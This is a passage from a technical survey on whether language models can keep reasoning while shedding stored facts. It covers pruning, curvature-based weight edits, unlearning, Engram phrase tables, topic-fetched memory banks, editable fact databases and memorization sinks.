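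Models that were smaller from the start showed the same difference. Meta trained all its OPT models on the same number of tokens. Closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% from the 30-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one, but on open-book questions even the 6.7-billion model stayed within 5% of the largest. Jin and colleagues suspect that the parameters needed to store facts grow in proportion to the number of facts, whereas one small, general mechanism can learn many kinds of pattern from a prompt. The capacity measurements described earlier support the claim about facts.

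None of these tasks requires a long chain of reasoning. A model that can copy an answer from a text or sort numbers into groups may still be unable to solve a competition problem.

Jin and colleagues also pruned the MLP and attention layers separately in one model. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, which agrees with the causal tracing results. Both kinds of layer mattered about equally for learning rules from the prompt. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) found that pruning attention did more harm in two 7-billion-parameter chat models, but it tested those models on reading comprehension and common sense. In BERT-type models, which it tested on filling in missing facts, pruning the MLP layers did more harm at moderate sparsity. MLP layers also contain more parameters than attention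 layers, so removing the same share of each deletes more from the MLP layers.

### Pruning reasoning models

The models in these experiments predate those trained to reason at length. The closest repeat on a reasoning model is *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, by Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025). They pruned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They tested it on AIME, FOLIO (logic problems), puzzles about the timing of events, and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts). The model answered MuSiQue closed-book and was scored on how much the words in its answers overlapped with those in the correct answers.

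| Sparsity (%) | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Timing puzzles | MuSiQue, closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 30 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| 70 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |

The closed-book score collapsed first, between 30% and 40% sparsity, as expected from Jin and colleagues' results. Performance on simple reasoning held up to about 60%. But performance on hard mathematics collapsed soon after recall, and at 60% sparsity the model solved no AIME problems. So pruning can separate recall from easy reasoning much better than from hard reasoning.

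The comparison has weaknesses. MuSiQue requires reasoning as well as recall, so the early collapse in its score could partly reflect trouble combining facts. Zhang and colleagues ran each test only once at each sparsity, and AIME has just 30 problems. They also pruned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its closed-book score started so low that it had little room to fall.

Rounding the weights separated reasoning from factual knowledge more cleanly than pruning did. With one common method of rounding to 3 bits, the Llama model's AIME score fell from 65.6% to 46.7%, compared with 23.3% after pruning half the weights. Its closed-book MuSiQue score fell to 11.9, slightly below the 13.5 after pruning. Zhang and colleagues recommend rounding over pruning for tasks that need knowledge, but their results support this only at 4 bits, where the model kept most of its closed-book score. The loss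 at 3 bits fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that coarse rounding sharply reduces how much a model can store.

Removing whole layers does more damage to reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models lost 20% to 25% of their layers and kept more than 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks. They often did worse on problems that require a written solution, such as those in GSM8K. This fits the experiments with looped models, since a model with fewer layers has fewer processing steps.

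Some apparent successes come from retraining. Developers often train a pruned model further to repair it, and *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that most of the pruned models it tested had received this training on GSM8K. These models did reasonably well on GSM8K but often produced nonsense on other reasoning questions.

### Choosing what a pruned model keeps

*Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning harms long-form reasoning more than ordinary language modelling. Pruning can even make a model slower. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took 23 minutes on 500 mathematics problems. With half its weights removed, it took 135 minutes because it wrote much longer reasoning, and it got fewer answers right.

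They trace part of the problem to how pruning algorithms choose weights. For each layer with weights W, an algorithm such as SparseGPT looks for pruned weights Ŵ that solve

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², with at most S non-zero weights in Ŵ

Here X contains the layer's inputs while the model processes sample text, called calibration text. The algorithm therefore protects whatever the model uses to process that text. Engineers normally take calibration text from the web, but a reasoning model mostly processes its own chain of thought, which looks quite different from web text.

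The proposed fix, Reasoning-Aware Compression, changes only X. The unpruned model first solves a set of problems, writing up to 8,192 tokens for each, and the algorithm then includes the layer inputs from that reasoning in X. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with half the weights removed. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model and test | Unpruned | Web text | Problems only | Problems and reasoning |
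|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model also finished the 500 problems in 35 minutes instead of 135. Calibrating with reasoning written by a larger model helped slightly less than calibrating with the model's own reasoning (87.6% on MATH-500 instead of 90.0%).

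Changing the calibration text can raise a score from 3.3% to 50%, so much of the damage to hard mathematics in the earlier results came from deleting the wrong weights. Half the weights in these models were largely unnecessary for school and competition mathematics. Lucas and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show whether the deleted half held facts. Nobody seems to have measured how much factual knowledge such a model loses, although that would directly test whether pruning can produce a cognitive core.

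Some of the remaining damage may be to the model's ability to finish with an answer rather than to its reasoning. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models with calibration text of this kind, then examined why pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model failed on problems that the unpruned model had solved. Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the share of attempts that never reached a final answer rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that ended in a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

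At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the unfinished attempts contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then looped until it ran out of tokens, and allowing four times as many tokens hardly improved accuracy. Yet when the researchers replayed the original model's solutions, the pruned model still gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above 90% at the correct stopping point. Nguyen and colleagues got pruned models to finish more often, and to answer more problems correctly, by adding a fixed vector to the models' internal vectors as they ran.

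At 70% sparsity, the model also mostly failed to recognise the stopping point, so heavy pruning causes deeper damage. But at moderate sparsity, a low score on a mathematics test can overstate how much reasoning a model has lost.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Pruning removes individual weights according to their effect on a layer's output. Merullo and colleagues instead removed patterns of weights that matter for only a few texts. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Because its training data is public, they could find passages it had memorised word for word.

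Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. If moving the weights slightly in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high. If the loss hardly changes, the direction is flat. The method has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W in the chosen MLP layers, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which show how changes in the output would affect the loss.
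2. Average these records into two smaller matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. They describe which activations tend to occur together, and likewise which gradients.
3. Combine the two to estimate the curvature for W: F ≈ G ⊗ A. This estimate is called K-FAC, for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, and the symbol ⊗ means that each entry of G multiplies the whole of A.
4. Split G into its independent directions uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ, and A into directions vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ. Each pair gives one direction in the weights, uᵢvⱼᵀ, whose curvature is about λᵢμⱼ.
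5. Rank the pairs by curvature and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share ρ of the total. Delete the rest.

The edited matrix is

W′ = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over the pairs kept, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

K-FAC approximates the curvature because the exact curvature is far too large to compute. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. K-FAC uses two smaller matrices, A and G, which have two million entries in total.

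Suppose λ takes the values 4 and 1, and μ takes the values 3 and 1. The four pairs have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. With ρ set to 60%, the method keeps only the pair with curvature 12, because that pair alone accounts for 60% of the total. Merullo and colleagues used this value of ρ on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model.

#### Why memorised text looks flat on average

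Deleting the flat directions to remove memorised text is consistent with earlier research linking memorisation to high curvature, because that research measured curvature for one example at a time. When a model has memorised a passage exactly, a small change to the weights involved can ruin its recall, so the loss for that passage rises steeply. But each passage depends on different directions, so a direction that is steep for one passage can be flat on average across many.

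If one of 1,000 texts is a memorised passage, a direction that serves only that passage might have a curvature of 100 for it and zero for the other 999, giving an average of 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 2 for every text, so its average is also 2. The passage's direction then has fifty times the curvature of the grammar direction on the passage itself, but only a twentieth of it on average.

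Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues confirmed the pattern in much smaller networks, where they could compute each layer's curvature exactly (*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, 2026). They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. Keeping only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all its accuracy on photographs but reduced its accuracy on the noise images from 100% to below 30%. In the last layer, they could not separate the two kinds of image at all.

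They also trained small transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples in the prompt. With long training, the transformers memorised the rules they had practised and got worse at new ones. Deleting flat directions from an MLP layer reversed about half of this decline, but the transformers lost the memorised rules. Deleting flat directions from the attention layer only made performance worse.

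### What survived the edit

Merullo and colleagues' edit affected some abilities far more than others. The table shows each group's range of scores as a share of the original model's score.

| Ability | Share of original score kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Open-book questions | 93–99 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

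The lowest recitation figure is for passages from the training data, and the 16% is for famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit. A rival method learned which weights to remove from a list of passages. It suppressed passages like those on the list almost as well as the curvature edit did, but left 60% of the quotations intact, so the curvature edit generalised better to text that nobody had selected for removal.

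The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.04 to 22.84. Perplexity matters here because a broken model also recites less. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing random attention heads from GPT-2 XL sometimes reduced recitation more than removing carefully chosen ones, but perplexity on one test rose from about 10 to 147. A rise of one-fifth is small by comparison and cannot explain why recitation almost disappeared while the model kept its ability to do logic.

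Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies, but barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city. The order of rarity is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the result is roughly what Karpathy wanted, a model that keeps basic knowledge but loses obscure facts.

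The edited model scored higher than the original on some logic tasks. The largest gain was on Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2%. In the worked example that Merullo and colleagues print, the problem is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answers "False", where the original answered "True", but it makes two mistakes that cancel out. It wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, and it also gets the order of operations wrong. One example cannot explain the whole gain, but it is a reason not to conclude from a few extra correct answers that removing facts improves reasoning.

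### Arithmetic as a fact or a skill

The model lost more in mathematics than in closed-book recall. The mathematics loss came from arithmetic, as one GSM8K problem shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both work out, in exactly the same words, that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160. Both then write 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model correctly gives 260 and the edited model gives 220.

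The model still planned the solution correctly but got the sum wrong. Other results fit this pattern. Accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. On a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score dropped by a third while the computer science score stayed the same.

Like the multiplication table, 20 + 80 + 160 = 260 is not a fact by the definition used here, but the model lost it along with facts. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may have a real procedure for addition that depends on precise weights which few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two, because deleting flat directions would damage both.

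This suggests that the edit separates weights that many texts use from weights that few texts use, rather than reasoning from facts. Logic mostly depends on the first group and facts on the second, but common facts survive and a specialised skill can be lost. The logic tests involve familiar operations, such as "and", "or" and putting three objects in order. A technique that appears only in advanced mathematics might be lost as easily as the name of a chief executive, but the experiment did not test this.

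The division also depends on the data used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues got a cleaner separation when they measured it only on correctly labelled images. Measuring it on text with more arithmetic might therefore protect arithmetic, much as calibration on reasoning protects reasoning during pruning. Flat directions are also not reserved for facts. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines further training to flat directions so that a model can learn or unlearn something without disturbing the rest, and models trained this way improved at mathematics and programming.

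Losing arithmetic may be less serious than it sounds for a cognitive core, because a calculator can do it instead. A developer could accept the loss if the model reliably used one.

### Unlearning facts to leave a "logic core"

*Digital Metabolism* goes further than Merullo and colleagues and proposes that forgetting facts makes a model reason better. Its method trains the model to forget, with four aims at once:

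- Answer correctly when the prompt supplies the fact.
- Give the correct answer a low probability when the prompt does not supply it.
- Prevent a simple classifier from reading the fact off the internal vectors at layer 20. The classifier keeps learning to find the fact, and the model keeps learning to hide it.
- Keep the model's predictions close to those of the original, so that its language does not fall apart.

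The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 15 facts about which country a city is in. Afterwards, the model could not recall any of the 15 on its own but still answered every question when the prompt contained the fact. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the level of chance for 15 options. Training the model only to answer from a supplied text had much less effect, leaving recall at 95% and classifier accuracy at 88.5%.

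The argument that this should spare reasoning is mathematical. Let g_fact and g_logic be the directions in which the weights would have to move to change factual recall and reasoning, and let δ measure their overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. After one small training step of size η that affects only facts,

change in reasoning loss ≤ η · δ · ‖g_fact‖ · ‖g_logic‖ + smaller terms

If δ is close to zero, forgetting does almost no harm. The measured overlap between recalling facts and answering from a supplied text was 0.11, but *Digital Metabolism* reports no measurement for mathematics. The bound also covers only a single step toward one of the four aims, whereas the real training took many steps toward all four.

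The evidence for better reasoning consists of sample answers to two GSM8K problems. The edited model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1", which *Digital Metabolism* interprets as reasoning taking over from recall. The paper reports no overall GSM8K score, and the original model had already solved both problems. The samples show a change in style, which *Digital Metabolism* concedes could be a side effect of keeping the model's predictions close to the original's.

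Fifteen facts are also a tiny part of what even a small model stores. At 2 bits per parameter, half a billion parameters could hold a billion bits, and naming one country out of about 200 takes fewer than 8 bits. Even if the experiment erased all 15 facts, it did not free a useful amount of space, and the resulting model is still very far from containing only logic.

### Erased or only suppressed

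A model that stops stating a fact may have lost it, or may still store it but be unable to produce it, like the models trained on unvaried biographies. Removing facts helps make a model smaller only if the model no longer stores them.

The 15 facts that *Digital Metabolism* tried to remove may still be in the model. A simple classifier failed to find them at one layer, but they could remain in other layers, or at the same layer in a form too complicated for that classifier to detect, as the paper acknowledges. The training method makes it quite likely that the model only suppresses the facts, since two of the method's four aims reward hiding an answer and neither requires discarding it.

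Merullo and colleagues are similarly cautious and do not claim to have removed memories completely. They expect memorised text to resurface after further training, citing *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by Lee and colleagues (2025). Some of it came back without further training when they made small changes to the position of the prompts. The average length of text that the model recited verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

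If knowledge returns after a little more training, a low closed-book score is weak evidence that a model has forgotten anything. It shows only that the model isn't using the knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the model took as long to relearn a removed fact as to learn one it had never seen.

Pruning has an advantage because a weight set to zero can't store part of a fact, although other weights may store the same information. The curvature edit leaves each matrix the same size, so it saves no memory even if it removes the facts. Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to train a smaller model from the start if it only had to reason, but they have not tried it.

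## Storing facts in a separate memory during training

Pruning and unlearning start from a finished model, in which facts and other abilities already share weights. A developer can instead store facts in a separate memory from the start of training. Training changes whichever weights reduce the prediction error, so if the memory already supplies a fact, learning it in the main network too does little to reduce that error. Researchers have built such memories from tables of phrases, blocks of parameters for each topic, and databases of readable text. Removing them harms factual recall much more than reading comprehension. It is less clear whether the main network reasons better when it stores fewer facts.

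### Engram, a table of phrases

A language model can use several layers to work out what a name refers to. In one example, the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented Wales in the first layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only at layer 6. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) that this wastes layers on something a table could supply in one step. Their table, Engram, holds vectors for short sequences of tokens.

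Suppose each word is one token and the model has just read "Wales". The lookup has four steps:

1. Treat tokens that differ only in form, such as capital and small letters, as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. Take the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".
3. Put each sequence through eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn it into row numbers. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
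4. Read the vectors in those 16 rows and join them into one long vector, e.

The vector e depends only on the phrase, so it may not suit the rest of the text. A gate therefore controls how much of it the model uses:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

Here h is the model's own vector at that position, which contains information from earlier words, and d is its length. W_K is a table of trained parameters, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The model then adds α · W_V e to its running total, where W_V is another trained table. If the retrieved vector conflicts with the context, α falls towards zero and the vector has little effect.

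The gate is sensitive to small changes in similarity. In the main experiment, where d is 2,560, a cosine similarity of only 0.1 between the two vectors gives α ≈ 0.99, and −0.1 gives α ≈ 0.01, ignoring some learned scaling factors. In the trained model, the gate opened most at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also after stock phrases such as "By the way", so the table holds patterns of language as well as facts.

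Ordinary next-token prediction trains the table together with the rest of the network, without anyone labeling facts. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheap, slow memory. Keeping a 100-billion-parameter table outside the graphics processor slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8%.

### How much storage to move into the table

Cheng and colleagues added the table to mixture-of-experts models with about 5.7 billion or 9.9 billion parameters, a tenth of them active for each token. They kept the total size and the computation per token fixed, and varied how many of the inactive parameters went to experts and how many to the table.

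Models of both sizes did best with 20% to 25% of the idle parameters moved into the table. In the larger model, this lowered the loss on new text from 1.7248 to 1.7109. The improvement is under 1%, but it required no extra parameters or computation. Even with about 60% of the idle parameters in the table, the models did as well as those with no table. Looking up phrases can apparently replace a large share of what experts do. Moving still more parameters made the models worse, because a table can't respond to context as an expert can.

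The main comparison used two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 specialised experts in each layer. The other had 55 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this saved into a memory table. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
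| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| CMMLU (a Chinese exam like MMLU) | 57.9 | 61.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects), closed-book | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The largest gain was in reasoning. MMLU and CMMLU mix reasoning with knowledge, and the two tests closest to pure recall improved least. (The paper's abstract gives 3.4 points for MMLU, but its detailed results show 3.0.) Both models had the same total number of parameters, so the small gains in recall make sense if recall depends on that total, as *Mixture of Parrots* found.

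Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to depth. Because the Engram model looks up names in memory, its early layers can start on harder processing. To test this, they compared the internal vectors of the two models. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the other model, and the Engram model's intermediate vectors came close to its final prediction in earlier layers. The explanation fits the experiments with looped models, where more processing steps improved reasoning without adding storage.

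The table may also free attention from linking neighbouring words. When the models had to find several items planted in a long text, Engram raised accuracy from 84.2% to 97.0%, even though Cheng and colleagues had chosen a version of Engram that was no better at predicting ordinary text.

### Switching Engram off

Cheng and colleagues also set the table's output to zero in the trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, including 29% on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the facts. The gap between recall and open-book answering was therefore wider than under Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit.

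The test provides little evidence about reasoning. The network was trained with the table in place, so switching the table off can cause errors unrelated to missing facts. Cheng and colleagues expected this to distort results on complex tasks, so they concentrated on the two extremes, factual recall and reading comprehension.

Much larger models now use Engram. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes Engram tables with 196 billion parameters, which also cover sequences of four tokens. The main network has another 552 billion, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes adding phrase tables with the same kind of gate to Alibaba's Qwen models. One of these, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 51.2 billion parameters in its tables and 125.7 billion elsewhere, according to *Millie 2* (2026), which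 describes a project to run the model on phones. In both models, the tables hold between 25% and 30% of all parameters, close to the share that worked best in the small experiments.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads from its tables in its second and fifteenth blocks, like the main Engram model, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads from its own only in the second block, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). In smaller experiments, Cheng and colleagues had found that a single table worked best at the second layer, and that splitting it between the second and sixth layers worked slightly better.

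### Changing a fact in a table of phrases

Correcting a fact by editing only the table, without changing the main network, is difficult because the table has rows for phrases rather than facts. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone called Alex who moves from one laboratory to another. The phrase "of Alex" occurs in many sentences about other matters, so changing its row could alter unrelated answers. A reworded question may also use rows that the edit did not change.

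Their method writes several wordings of each fact and finds a change in the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. It then divides that change among the rows by minimising

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

B contains the desired changes in output, A shows which rows each wording uses, and U contains the changes to the rows, where uⱼ is the change to row j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common phrases, so the method mostly changes rows that few other texts use.

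After the edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of paraphrases. Its score on questions about other subjects fell only slightly, from 86.8% to 85.2%. Simply training the rows at the subject's name worked almost as well on the edited prompts (99.0%) but on only 59.1% of paraphrases. The model could also use the changed facts in multi-step questions when it wrote out its reasoning.

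This makes the table a convenient place to change facts, but a successful edit does not prove that the old facts were stored there. The edit may only override information stored elsewhere, as with ROME.

### Memories fetched by topic

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2026) organises facts by topic instead. A small "anchor" model is always in use, while a much larger bank of parameters stays in storage. For each question, the system fetches a few blocks from the bank and attaches them to the anchor's MLP layers, making them slightly wider.

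To decide which texts belong together, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16, and repeated this until they had four levels. A question about a rare metal might lead from a broad science group to one on chemistry and then to one on the elements. If a block at level l has sₗ parameters, then

fetched parameters = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

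parameters in the bank = 16s₁ + 16²s₂ + 16³s₃ + 16⁴s₄

The main experiments used only the first three levels. The smallest anchor had 160 million parameters and fetched another 18 million at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion. A phone could keep the anchor and the broadest blocks in fast memory and leave the rest in slower storage.

Every training document changes the anchor, but a block at the third level changes only when a document belongs to its group, on average one document in 4,096. Unrelated text therefore seldom overwrites a rare fact in that block, while the anchor should learn mainly what recurs across topics. Each anchor was trained alone on 1.1 trillion tokens, then together with its bank on another 1.1 trillion.

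The extra training and parameters could improve a model even if the blocks weren't matched to topics. To measure this effect, Pouransari and colleagues also trained one generic block, the same size as the fetched blocks, that the anchor could use for every question. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Anchor size and type of test | After first stage | With generic block | With fetched blocks |
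|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million, specific knowledge | 34.1 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 160 million, common knowledge | 45.9 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410 million, specific knowledge | 40.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 410 million, common knowledge | 52.3 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion, specific knowledge | 49.7 | 51.3 | 54.9 |
| 1.4 billion, common knowledge | 61.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Fetching by topic raised scores by about four points on tests of specific knowledge and by almost nothing on tests of common knowledge, as intended. These labels are approximate, since the specific-knowledge group includes tests of everyday common sense as well as trivia.

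The effect on rare facts was much larger. When asked for the atomic numbers of the elements that training text mentions least, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time without memories and 83% with them. Blocking access to the most relevant sixteenth of the bank cut the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy across all elements from 70% to 20%. A developer could withhold a whole topic this way but could not correct a single atomic number, because the parameters in each block of the bank store many facts mixed together.

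Pouransari and colleagues also added memory banks to already trained open models and kept the original weights frozen. The score of Google's Gemma 3 270M on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2%. A separate memory can evidently help with recall even when the main network is unchanged.

### Facts in an editable database

Engram and Apple's banks store facts as numbers that people can't read, and neither stops the main network from memorising the facts too. Limited-memory language models address both problems. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) starts with the example of a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. The model should learn that people have mothers, birthdays and birthplaces, because that applies to many texts, but it should look up the date and the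 names.

GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents of the training text, and a smaller model was trained to mark the rest. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value (for example, Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio). To get a value, the language model trained on this text writes a query with the subject and relation, and the system inserts the value from the closest match into the output.

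In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written queries with vectors. Their model produces a marker when it is about to state a fact. The system then finds the vector in the store that is most similar to the model's internal vector at that point, and inserts the text stored with that vector. Each entry can be any short piece of text and includes a record of its source document.

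#### A loss that skips facts

Ordinary training penalises a model for every token it fails to predict. Co-LMLM leaves out the tokens inside marked facts:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t outside M

M is the set of positions occupied by marked facts. If "Ajaccio" is a marked fact, this term does not penalize the model for giving it a low probability, and so never trains the model to produce it. The model is still penalized if it fails to produce the marker that starts a lookup or to predict the text after the fact.

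An additional loss term trains the search. For every marked fact, the training data includes a question that the fact answers, such as "Where was Napoleon born?" The model learns to make its vector at the marker similar to its vector for that question and different from its vectors for other questions.

The method can't prevent all memorisation, because the annotators miss some facts and a fact that stays in the text still influences predictions of the words around it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. But they also measured how well their model could predict the hidden answers while it trained on facts about invented authors. A model with the ordinary loss soon learned to predict them, whereas the limited-memory model's error stayed high throughout. This shows more directly than a low exam score that the limited-memory model never learned the answers.

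#### Accuracy with and without the store

Feldman and colleagues trained models of 135 million and 360 million parameters. The table shows results for the larger models, which were trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web text. The store for these tests had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia. FactScore is the percentage of correct claims in generated biographies. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual statement.

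| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The SimpleQA score is similar to GPT-4o-mini's. The comparison gives Co-LMLM an advantage, since it can look facts up and the test is meant to measure what models know without doing so, but it shows how much a good store can help a very small network. The earlier version, which used written queries, improved less. Its 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9% on FactScore, against 14.0% for an ordinary model and 12.8% for the same model with its database off.

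Both kinds of limited-memory model did about as well on general tests of language understanding as ordinary models of the same size. They also predicted text better when they could look up facts.

Their remaining errors help show whether a model that lacks facts can identify which facts to look up. Forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model often failed to start a lookup that would have helped. Most of its PopQA errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it seldom misused a correct one.

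#### Deleting an entry

A developer can make the model forget a fact by deleting its entry. Both groups tested this with TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, by removing the entries for 5% of the data. Afterwards, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model that had never trained on them. The model's other scores did not fall. A standard unlearning method, which changes the weights, removed some general ability and some knowledge of the remaining authors.

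Deletion works this well only for facts that were never stored in the weights. An unmarked fact would remain in the main network, and a fact that appears under several entries could also survive deletion if the developer misses one.

### Memorization sinks

A further design keeps memorised text inside the network, but in neurons that a developer can remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) wanted a model to learn from repeated passages without being able to recite them. They first trained one set of neurons only on repeated text and a separate, general set only on the remaining text. This failed partly because the general neurons learned less without the repeated text. They also came to depend on the memorising neurons, so removing those made the model worse at predicting new text. Storing facts in separate parameters therefore does not guarantee that they can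 be removed without damaging the model.

Memorization sinks avoid this by letting every passage change the general neurons. Each passage also switches on its own fixed subset of a pool of "sink" neurons, and those neurons stay off for most other passages. The general neurons accumulate information that many passages share. Other text repeatedly overwrites the details specific to one passage there, but those details survive in the sink neurons. Because any given sink neuron is usually off, the general neurons can't come to depend on it.

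In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised passages and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new text about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. So the method kept the benefit of the repeated text, but much of the memorisation may have stayed in the general neurons.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gave each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles its own selection of sinks in a one-billion-parameter model. Every MLP layer had 500 general neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks. Switching from an article's sinks to those of the most similar other article removed most facts that only the original article contained, but facts that appeared in several articles survived. The results closely matched those of a model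 retrained without the article, and general scores matched those of an ordinary transformer.

In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the researchers tried to bring removed knowledge back with further training. After standard unlearning, the knowledge returned within ten training steps, whereas the model with sinks resisted relearning it. This is good evidence that the knowledge was gone from the general neurons and not just suppressed. The drawback is that the system must identify which article a question concerns before it can switch on the right sinks, and in the Wikipedia tests the researchers supplied this information.

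### Whether the main network knows less

As with unlearning, a low score with the memory off may mean that the main network lacks the facts or only that it can't retrieve them. Engram's results are consistent with both explanations. If the table identifies "Princess of Wales" as Diana and later layers supply her date of birth, switching off the table would make the date inaccessible without deleting it. Qwen2.5 similarly has single neurons that each give access to facts about one entity.

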